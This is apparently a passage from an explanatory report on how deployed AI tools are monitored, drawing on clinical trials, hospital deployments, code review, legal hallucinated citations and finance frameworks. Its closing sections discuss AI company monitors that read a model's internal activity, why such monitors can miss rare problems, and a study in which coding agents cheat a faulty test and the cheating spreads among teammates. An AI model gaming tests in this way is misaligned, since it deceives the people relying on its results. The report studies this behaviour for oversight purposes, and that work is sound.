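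The doctors also had to judge care from written records. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better treatment. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two Nigerian clinics, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by having on-site physicians who saw the same patients assess the care plans. Pairs of doctors in the Kenyan study often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

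In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven of them about patients whose officers had AI Consult. Penda's review found no case in which the tool's advice created a new risk. Following its alerts would probably have prevented or reduced harm in three of the seven cases. One of these three patients was an infant who died after AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment of breathing. The alerts did not display reliably at that stage, so it is unclear whether the officer saw them. Such reports can reveal serious failures, but they cannot provide an escape rate because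 they depend on someone noticing and reporting a problem.

### The randomised trial

Four days after the rollout study ended, researchers began enrolling patients in a larger test of patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without version 2. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

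The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, but the interval also includes no effect and a small increase in failures.

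The panel found clearer differences in 2,000 visit records, where the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. There are several possible reasons this did not lead to a clear benefit for patients. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better with little treatment. Some of the officers without the tool had probably used it in the earlier rollout and learned from it, which would make the two groups more alike. The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect, which would take more than 100,000 patients.

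The trial randomised access to AI Consult, so it did not test a safeguard against the tool's errors. Every officer with the tool was equally free to ignore it, and officers without it saw no AI advice. The odds ratio, like the average gains in the simulated tasks, combines the benefit of good advice with the harm from bad advice, so it can't show how well officers rejected bad advice. To test a safeguard, researchers would have to give both groups the tool and vary how officers check its advice.

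Reviewers judged that the tool caused none of the hospital admissions or deaths, which were about equally common in both groups (14 patients with the tool and 17 without). Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance "safe" in their abstract, but in the discussion they explain that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms and that its results do not establish equal safety.

### How two results from one trial can point in opposite directions

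Public accounts of the trial can seem to contradict each other because they use different measures. The University of Birmingham gives the crude failure rates, 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without, while Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in failures, based on the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77.

Both can be correct because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. Randomisation balanced the number of officers in each group but not the number of patients they saw at each clinic. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic in the trial, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the figures were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to AI, such as sicker patients, the crude comparison will make the tool look worse than it is.

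The table shows how this could happen at these two clinics. The patient numbers come from the trial, but the failure rates are invented.

| Clinic | Patients without the tool | Failure rate without | Patients with the tool | Failure rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 4% | 1,088 | 3% |
| Pipeline | 585 | 1% | 90 | 0.75% |
| Both together | 986 | 2.2% | 1,178 | 2.8% |

In this example, the tool reduces treatment failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients who had it attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

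The adjusted analysis deals with the imbalance by letting each clinic and each officer have a different underlying failure rate. It was the trial's main analysis and is a better guide to the tool's effect than the crude rates. But the trial recorded only 196 failures among 103 officers, fewer than two each on average, so there was little data to separate the tool's effect from differences between officers.

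Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. These 14 results are not independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Overall, the researchers estimate that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

### What officers did with the red alerts

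Separately from the comparison between groups, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers did not follow 232 of the alerts, and the panel considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

These totals don't show whether officers rejected the right alerts. A flow diagram in the trial paper by Agweyu and colleagues gives the breakdown.

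| Panel's view of the alert | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |

Officers fully followed 9 of the 42 alerts in the last two rows and partly followed another 16. They therefore followed bad advice at least partly in 25 of 42 cases, or 60% (95% confidence interval roughly 45% to 73%). This is close to the 58% in the audit of version 1, although the tool's design, the reviewers and the type of advice all differed. With only 42 cases, the true rates could still differ considerably, but there is no sign that version 2 made officers much better at rejecting bad advice.

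Officers showed some ability to tell safe alerts from unsafe ones. They rejected 17 of the 42 unsafe alerts (40%) and 22% of those that the panel considered definitely or mostly safe. If they had rejected 23.2% of alerts at random, they would have rejected about 10 of the unsafe ones, so their judgement may have stopped about seven more than chance.

Of the 716 decisions the panel judged unjustified, 701 were to follow an alert only partly or not at all. The 71.6% therefore mostly reflects officers not acting on advice the panel considered good, rather than accepting bad advice. The panel approved of 180 of the 195 decisions to follow an alert fully, but only 18 of the 232 decisions not to follow one at all. However, the panel worked from records, and officers may have had reasons they did not write down, such as a patient's refusal of a test.

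Forcing officers to obey red alerts would have prevented the refusals that the panel considered mistakes, but it would also have made them follow all 42 unsafe alerts. Whether patients would have benefited depends on how serious the two kinds of error were, which the counts don't measure.

The review also covered only red alerts, so it could not reveal problems that the tool failed to flag. The rollout study by Korom and colleagues gives some indication of how common these were. The doctors who rated visits for the study found treatment errors in 68% of those where the tool's last response on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. An officer who sees a green tick has no advice to reject, so her freedom to ignore the tool doesn't protect the patient from an error that it missed.

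## What has monitoring found in other health systems?

The audit at Penda Health needed 30 doctors to review patients' records. Repeating that every month would be expensive, so health systems mostly rely on cheaper signals, such as edits, user ratings, automated scores and incident reports. Several published accounts describe what staff learned from those signals in live use and what they changed as a result. Most were written by people who build or run the tool. They know the system well and can access its logs, but they have an interest in showing that their oversight works.

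### What each signal records

If a draft reply wrongly tells the warfarin patient she can take ibuprofen, her doctor might do any of the four things in the table, which also lists the trace each would probably leave.

| What the doctor does | Edit log | Override log | User rating | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the yes to a no | Small change | Override | Perhaps a thumbs-down | Usually none |
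| Adds a greeting but leaves the yes | Small change | Override | None, or a thumbs-up | Only if someone notices the error or harm |
| Sends the draft unchanged | No change | Acceptance | None, or a thumbs-up | Only if someone notices the error or harm |
| Writes her own reply without reading the draft | Full replacement | Override | None | None |

The logs in the first two rows look the same, although one doctor stopped the error and the other sent it. This is common because clinicians in live pilots edited nearly every draft before sending it, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Edits are more informative when somebody reads them. If doctors keep correcting doses, for example, engineers know to check how the system handles doses.

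Several measures can look favourable even when care has improved little or not at all. In the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues, health workers were very satisfied with an LLM's feedback and changed their prescribing for more than half of patients after seeing it. Doctors who later read the notes also preferred the assisted plans. But the on-site physicians, who had examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement.

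### Stanford's checks on ChatEHR

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) defines the three kinds of monitoring used at Stanford Health Care: system integrity (whether the software runs without faults), performance (whether its outputs stay accurate) and impact (whether clinicians and patients benefit). Each monitoring plan specifies who reviews a measure, how often, and what they must do if it changes.

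Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, apply this scheme to ChatEHR, a Stanford system that connects LLMs to patients' records. The researchers work for the organisation that built and runs ChatEHR. The system has seven automations that each perform one fixed task, and a chat window where clinicians can ask anything about a patient's record.

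A fixed task is easier to monitor. The team tests each automation on a set of past cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on, and repeats the test whenever the underlying model changes. It also re-extracts data for some of the same patients to detect faults in the data feed. In routine use, clinicians record whether they agree with the output. They agreed with one automation on 81% of the patients it flagged as possible candidates for hospice care. A fifth of the patients they confirmed were then referred to inpatient hospice care.

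These figures cover only flagged patients, so they don't show how many suitable patients the automation missed. A low figure can be acceptable. The team aims for only about 10% of the flags from its surgical infection screen to be correct, because it designed the screen to catch as many infections as possible and accepts many false alarms as a result.

Nobody can prepare a complete set of test questions for the chat window, so the team collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and uses software to compare a sample of AI-written summaries with the patient's record. Only about 5% of users gave any feedback, and two thirds of it was positive. The software, however, found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary across 719 summaries. Of these, 0.73 were hallucinations, which had no basis in the record, and 1.60 were inaccuracies, which contradicted it. Half of the summaries contained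 at least two unsupported claims.

Some of those claims may have been flagged wrongly. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, only 47% of the claims that an automated checker refuted were genuine errors. If the same share applied at Stanford, a summary would still contain about one genuine error on average. The software also checked only what the summaries stated, so it could not detect omissions.

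The sample covered a tenth of conversations from 9 September to 1 December 2025. If those conversations were typical, ChatEHR produced nearly 17,000 unsupported claims in that period. Nobody knows how many of those claims clinicians noticed, or how many influenced a note or decision. Stanford tells users in a training video to verify outputs before relying on them, but the monitoring did not measure whether they did.

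The error rate had barely changed since the pilot in July, when the software found 2.49 unsupported claims per summary. The team had reviewed those errors by hand and found that they were mostly events in the wrong order, confused numbers, or actions attributed to the wrong person. This is much more useful to engineers than a thumbs-down without a comment, because they can address particular kinds of mistake.

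### Feedback from people who chose to give it

Stanford researchers also built MedAgentBrief, which drafts the part of a discharge summary that describes a patient's hospital stay. Eleven physicians tried it for ten weeks in 2025, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The software emailed them new drafts every night, 1,274 in all, and the physicians decided whether to use them. They used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges.

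In safety feedback on 100 summaries, the physicians reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated 88% of the unedited drafts as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. Two investigators reviewed that draft and decided that the instruction in question posed no risk. Stanford University (2026) reported that the study showed the summaries were safe.

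That conclusion depends heavily on which summaries received feedback. Physicians commented on 88 of the 219 summaries they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't use. If they rejected some drafts because of mistakes, the feedback underrepresents the worst ones. If, for example, 20% of the used drafts and 50% of the unused ones left something out, the omission rate would appear to be about 24% with the pilot's mix of feedback but would be 33% across all the discharges.

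The bias could also run the other way, since a physician who finds a mistake has more reason to write a comment than one who finds none. As in the AMIE trial, the count leaves out any hallucination that the physicians missed. Even if they noticed every one, two cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%.

The pilot's hallucination rate may look so much lower than ChatEHR's partly because hallucinations were counted differently. Physicians reported hallucinations in 2 of 100 MedAgentBrief drafts, while software found about 73 hallucinations per 100 ChatEHR summaries, a figure that may include false alarms. The tools also differ. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, MedAgentBrief checks its own draft for unsupported claims before a physician sees it.

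The ratings were also of the unedited drafts, so they give some idea of how often the drafts were wrong, but not of how many mistakes remained in the finished discharge summaries. To find that out, researchers would have had to compare the finished summaries with the patients' records.

User feedback can still indicate which kinds of error are common. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. As at Stanford, they reported missing information more often than hallucinations. Omissions are probably harder to notice than hallucinations, so the difference is unlikely to come from physicians overlooking hallucinations. But hallucinations can be serious. One summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate".

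*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports on a chatbot for cataract patients at an Indian eye hospital. Over 24 weeks, seven experts verified 91.71% of its responses and rated 84.52% of its medical answers as accurate. This was feasible because patients and their companions sent only 1,992 messages. Because the experts checked nearly all the responses, the accuracy figure depends much less on voluntary feedback, although they could still have missed errors.

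### When complaints become less common

Hyperscribe, made by Canvas Medical, listens to a visit and turns the conversation into entries in the patient's record, such as a diagnosis or a medication order. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) analysed 107 comments from clinicians who used Hyperscribe between September and December 2025. Canvas Medical funded the work, and four of the nine authors are its employees or contractors.

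The comments led to specific fixes. One clinician complained that Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The engineers found that one of the model's instructions was vague about who was speaking. They rewrote it and switched to speech-recognition software that was better at telling voices apart. Only two more comments mentioned the problem. The engineers also redesigned the recording controls after clinicians found that they couldn't stop a paused session.

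Over the three months, the share of comments that reported errors fell from 78.6% to 30.0%, while the share with praise rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah, Hines and colleagues take this as evidence that their oversight works, but the share of error reports can fall without any reduction in errors. For example, eleven error reports are 78.6% of 14 comments but about 30% of 37. To calculate an error rate, the team would need to know how many visits the comments represent and how many errors nobody reported. The team acknowledges that its sample may contain too many enthusiastic users.

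Their controlled tests are a better measure. Twenty clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, mostly from real visits, and an LLM used the criteria to grade notes from seven versions of Hyperscribe. The median score rose from 84% to about 95%. The first four versions, which included changes to instructions, safeguards and how the system detects tasks, all scored between 83% and 84%, and the jump came when the team switched to newer language models.

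Most of the measured gain in the notes came from better models rather than from the engineers' earlier repairs, though the repairs may have helped in ways the scores didn't capture, such as making the recording easier to control. The exercise took 919 hours of clinicians' time, which helps explain why health systems are tempted to use comments and ratings instead.

### Choosing which conversations to review

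Grow Therapy, a US mental health company, has an AI coach that clients can talk to between therapy sessions. Clients had 352,649 conversations with it over about ten months. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) argues that clinicians could not carefully check every response at this scale. Three of the paper's five authors work for Grow Therapy and a fourth advises it.

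A second LLM checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. When it detects a serious concern, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist. Another LLM later scores every conversation for quality. Clinicians review some of the low-scoring conversations and safety alerts, along with a random sample of unflagged conversations.

Reviewers found that the safety system sent some people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted its thresholds. They also found that the coach sided with clients too readily in disputes with other people. As a client's view of events built up over a long conversation, the model increasingly repeated it. The company reduced how much of the earlier conversation the model could use. Scult and colleagues say that follow-up evaluations confirmed both improvements,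 but they give no figures.

Clients might never report these faults, because someone who hears that she is right about an argument may well be pleased. The same problem affects one of the company's own measures. By that measure, clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations, but a coach that agrees with everything could raise that figure while giving worse support.

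Reviewers confirmed quality problems about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. That makes flags a good way to decide what to read first, but the share of all problems they find also depends on how many conversations the software flags. If it flags a share *q* of conversations, the flagged ones contain

4*q* / (1 + 3*q*)

of the problems. At 5%, the flagged conversations would contain only 17% of the problems. The software would have to flag 20% of conversations to include half of them. Scult and colleagues do not report *q*, so their claim that flagging captures a "substantial proportion" of problems is hard to assess. Still, the company can use its random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate what the software misses.

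### Faults that staff found by testing

Duke University Health System runs Scout, which searches a patient's record and answers questions with a citation for each claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues belong to the institute that developed and operates Scout. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), they report 80,465 logged tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. The log records who used Scout, what those users asked for and how much it cost, but the researchers did not measure accuracy again during this period.

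Yeh and colleagues describe two defects, both of which staff found through deliberate checks. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a task that drafted discharge summaries saw that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers familiar with how doctors write such notes could spot the errors. The team told the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose, and later extended this rule to all of Scout. They report that the team caught the fault before clinical use and that no wrong dose entered a patient's chart.

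In May, testing showed that Scout could answer without evidence if part of its search failed at the wrong moment. The software had checked for evidence only once, when the search finished. Engineers moved the check to just before Scout writes its answer and added two tests that every new version must pass. They also let users report errors from within the application, because informal messages took too long to sort as use grew.

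At Duke, users can save an instruction as a reusable task. Before 6 to 20 people share a task, its creators must evaluate at least 30 runs. This testing can miss uncommon faults, since a fault that affects 2% of runs has a 55% chance of not appearing in 30. Only two of the 752 saved tasks had completed approval for use across the health system. For a personal task, Duke requires no further evidence and relies on the user to check the output every time.

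In an earlier randomised trial of Scout, researchers checked 187 claims by hand and found no invented content. This result is encouraging but compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. If a fault emerges later, staff can use the detailed logs to identify users who may have received affected answers.

### Note-taking tools and the errors left after review

AI note-taking tools record a visit and draft the clinical note. More studies have examined their live use than that of most generative tools in medicine, but few measure whether clinicians find mistakes in the drafts. *For the record*, a review of 57 studies, found the most consistent evidence for less time on documentation and a lower self-reported burden. Evidence about accuracy came mainly from simulations and single sites.

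Shah, Hines and colleagues describe the same gap, although they have a commercial reason to emphasise it. A randomised trial comparing two note-taking tools among 238 physicians focused on efficiency. It recorded occasional inaccuracies but had no systematic way to describe or resolve them. Afshar and colleagues followed 20 clinicians through 8,527 visits and measured documentation time and burnout, but not the accuracy or completeness of the notes.

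Without that information, a shorter editing time is as ambiguous as a low override rate. Missed errors could do considerable harm. *For the record* cites an estimate that 1.47% of sentences in AI-written notes are hallucinations, and that 44% of those could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. At that rate, every three 50-sentence notes would contain about one such sentence, on average, before review.

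To count the errors that remain after review, researchers would have to compare the signed note with a recording of the visit. The tool already makes this recording, but products differ in how long they keep it, and *For the record* describes automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate. Before the first visit, a study team would therefore have to arrange to keep the recordings with patients' consent, because they could otherwise be deleted.

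Measuring time is still useful, because people can also misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In the MedAgentBrief pilot, more than 65% of physicians thought the tool saved them time, but the measured saving was not statistically significant.

### Use that nobody could measure

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they may use with patients' information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the department had no way to measure how widely clinicians used the tools in care. This account comes from an independent watchdog, unlike most of those from Stanford, Duke and the companies.

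The inspectors could only look for indirect signs of use. One online discussion group about VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days, but that figure doesn't show how many used the tool with patients. Staff had also shared 135 prompts through an internal application. The inspectors classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising.

The VA already had stricter rules for AI tools it classed as "high-impact", which required testing before launch, continuing monitoring and human oversight. It applied that label to its AI note-taking tool but not to the chat tools, although many of the shared prompts were for similar tasks. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for checking the output. The inspectors rejected the comparison because the chat tools write new text instead of finding existing pages.

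They then searched the department's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is very weak evidence that AI caused no harm, because the system had no category for AI and the department could not identify which records AI had helped to write. If the warfarin patient started bleeding after taking ibuprofen, staff might report a medication error without knowing that the advice came from an AI draft. Penda could connect its safety reports to AI Consult because it knew which officers had the tool.

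Patients are unlikely to fill this gap, because they may notice bad advice from a doctor without knowing that AI wrote it. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) notes that patients and families often detect harm early but usually can't see when a health system is using AI.

After the inspectors raised their concerns, the VA's patient safety centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and train staff to recognise when AI contributed to an incident. The department also agreed to develop rules for clinical use of the chat tools, including testing and monitoring, with a target date of April 2027. The new category will help only when the person filing a report knows AI was involved, so the department will also need a way to mark records that AI helped write.

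## What evidence exists outside medicine?

The VA could not tell which records AI had helped to write. Software companies have less trouble with this because their systems record every change to the code and who proposed and approved it. Courts also create a public record when they discover that a lawyer has cited a case an AI invented. The finance sector and the AI companies have published more about how they want to monitor AI than about how often monitoring works.

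### Code review at a software company

Code review is the software industry's usual form of verification. A developer submits each change as a "pull request", and a colleague normally reads it before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in April 2026, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

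| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Even among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. Reviewers approved the rest without comment, which is as ambiguous as leaving a draft unedited.

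Yet the share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. If review had collapsed and let through many obvious faults, reverts should have risen, so this is useful evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

It says much less about how many errors reviewers missed. A revert happens only if the code contains an error, the review misses it, someone notices it later, and the team decides to undo the change instead of patching it. Using the earlier symbols for the error rate and the catch rate, the share of changes that the team reverts is

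*e* × (1 − *d*) × *n* × *u*,

where *n* is the share of escaped errors that someone notices and *u* is the share of those that the team handles by undoing the change.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain an error and reviewers catch 60. Developers later notice 20 of the other 40 and revert 10. Now suppose hurried reviewers catch only 30 and, because fewer people know the code well, developers notice only 21 of the 70 that escape. If they again revert half of those they notice, that is about 10. The revert rate is about the same, but the number of unnoticed errors in the product has risen from 20 to 49.

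The study's researchers also estimate that bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, which is harder to read as good news. Some of these fixes may repair AI-written code that passed review, while others may address old bugs that AI has made easier to fix. The researchers couldn't separate the two because they didn't have the company's list of reported bugs. They did check whether developers who had just submitted AI-written code were especially likely to submit a bug fix in the next two weeks, and found no meaningful difference after accounting for how busy those developers were.

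The study mainly compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using other developers to control for general trends. Nobody assigned similar changes to human or AI review, so the flat revert rate doesn't show that AI reviewers catch as many errors as the people they partly replaced. He et al. warn that reverts miss defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code, and that the company may have used AI for its safer changes.

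### Invented citations in court

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and LLMs sometimes invent these decisions. The first safeguard is the lawyer's professional duty to confirm that each case exists and is described accurately in the brief. If the lawyer doesn't check, the opposing lawyer, a court clerk or the judge may still notice the error.

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark dispute in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. He filed more false citations after the court questioned the first ones. The judge entered a default judgment against his client and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs.

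In April 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin began collecting cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by November 2026. Many involve people who represented themselves, whose filings no professional had checked. About 60% of the US cases in his data involve self-represented people and 40% involve lawyers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts only US decisions that involve a lawyer. It lists 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

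These cases prove that invented citations get past lawyers, but not how often. Calculating the escape rate would require a count of all drafts that contained an invented citation, including those a lawyer corrected before filing, and nobody records the corrected ones. If lawyers had corrected another 361 drafts in 2026, the 361 known failures would mean an escape rate of 50%, but if they had corrected 36,100, the rate would be about 1%.

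The numerator is also incomplete, because a filing enters the list only after a later check has caught the error and a court has written about it. The UNC librarian finds it "somewhat chilling" that the known cases are only those in which someone got caught. Charlotin likewise states that the database does not track all fake citations. A rising count could therefore mean that lawyers were checking less or that judges were checking more.

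Lists of the known cases differ. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 US cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had flagged 889 and 797. All of them depend on what courts choose to report, so comparing them wouldn't reveal filings that no court mentioned. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a British list that reached 100 entries in October 2026, some of them only suspected or disputed. Lawyers account for 18% of entries in Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, and people representing themselves for 64%, but Lee warns that this doesn't establish which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many filings each group produced with AI.

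The same gap makes the recent trend hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools and may well be right, but lawyers could also be checking more carefully, or courts could be tiring of writing about the problem.

Citation accuracy has not improved steadily from one model to the next. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models. Early models invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose more obscure ones, which gives lawyers more to check.

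Liu and colleagues also tested AI citation checkers on 1,300 passages, most of them from real briefs in which the researchers had planted errors. A GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases caught 84.4% of the false citations. Judging from its overall score, only about 40% of its warnings were correct, even though false citations were far more common in the test than they should be in a finished brief. The agent caught 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because it lacked access to the page numbers in commercial databases.

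### From a filing to a ruling

Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary restraining order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appeal decision and quoted invented passages of the disputed law. The court said that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the draft should never have gone on the record. In October 2026, an appeals court set aside a later injunction in the case and ordered the case transferred to another judge.

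Haber argues in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* that such errors can spread through professional records and gain authority each time someone repeats them. This is a legal theory, and Haber does not measure the spread. A well-known example from 2023 partly supports it. A New York judge sanctioned lawyers who had cited several nonexistent cases, and he attached one of the fakes to his opinion as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis loaded the fake case's full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited, but removed it within days. Three years later, only one other court had cited the fake, and it did so while disciplining a lawyer. But this was the most notorious invented case in American law, and an obscure one might last longer.

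Scientific papers allow a better measurement of invented references because researchers can search their reference lists in bulk. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail to match any database, so the team used the failure rate from before LLMs became common as a baseline and treated the excess as invented.

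They also obtained 30,981 manuscripts rejected by moderators at arXiv, a server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Having both rejected and accepted papers let them estimate the share of nonexistent references that passed moderation, which cannot be calculated from the legal lists. They put it at 78.8%. This rate covers only the moderation step, where moderators do not set out to check references, and it excludes anything authors corrected before submitting.

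Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. That figure probably overstates the share that gets past journals overall, because the sample includes only published papers and so leaves out invented references in papers that journals rejected.

### A framework from finance

Banks and insurers have long had rules for "model risk", the danger of losses or other harm from a faulty or misused model. In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, Breeden (2025) asks how those rules should apply to LLMs. The paper proposes a framework but reports no trial of its proposals and no error rate from a bank. Breeden runs the consultancy that published it.

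Breeden doubts that people can reliably monitor a system that rarely fails. He cites fading attention, the tendency to miss rare targets, and automation bias, and says psychologists have "proven" the problem. The research on rare targets supports his concern but, as with doctors' drafts, doesn't show how many mistakes a bank employee would miss.

Breeden proposes instead that people write a list of statements that should be true of any acceptable message. A second LLM then compares a sample of the system's messages with each statement and sends doubtful messages to a person. He argues that this avoids the weakness of asking an LLM judge a vague question, such as whether a message is ethical. Fox and colleagues' tests on clinical notes partly support breaking the question up, although their judges still missed most omissions.

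Sampling also limits how many errors the method can catch. Suppose a bank's system sends 100,000 messages, of which 100 contain a serious error, and the second LLM reads 5% of them. The sample would contain about five of the errors. If the LLM flagged 60% of those and the reviewer recognised every flagged error, the bank would find three. That might alert the bank to a fault in the system, but 97 customers would still have the wrong information.

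Breeden's most practical advice is about what to do after an alarm. He suggests keeping staff who can do the work without AI, and keeping another model running and monitored so that it can take over. He expects managers to hesitate to disconnect a system they depend on, so he wants them to decide in advance the limits at which they will disconnect it.

According to Galileo's *Model Risk Management Framework*, in April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced the US guidance that Breeden builds on, but kept its main principles, including independent validation. The new guidance describes generative AI as novel and rapidly evolving.

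### Monitors at AI companies

AI companies can look for problems inside a model as well as in its output. Anthropic has trained Claude, its AI model, to translate its own internal activity into readable text. A monitor could search that text for problems that don't show in the model's answers, but only if the translation is accurate.

An outsider would need to know how often a monitor flags harmless activity in live traffic and how often it misses a real problem in order to judge it. Misses are very hard to measure when problems are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a serious problem, and a monitor flags 90% of those conversations and 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 real problems and 9,999 harmless conversations. It would miss 10 problems among nearly 990,000 unflagged conversations. Reviewers who read a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations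 would most likely find none of the 10, and might wrongly conclude that the monitor misses nothing. A company would also have to plant known problems in the traffic, but planted problems may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

### When AI agents read each other's work

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, increasingly build on one another's output. Errors can spread from agent to agent this way, and a check on the final result may not stop them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this spread in 17 simulated experiments with about 20,000 agents, setting out the plans in advance.

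Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which Vaid counted as cheating. Many of the agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether each submission had been "accepted" or "rejected".

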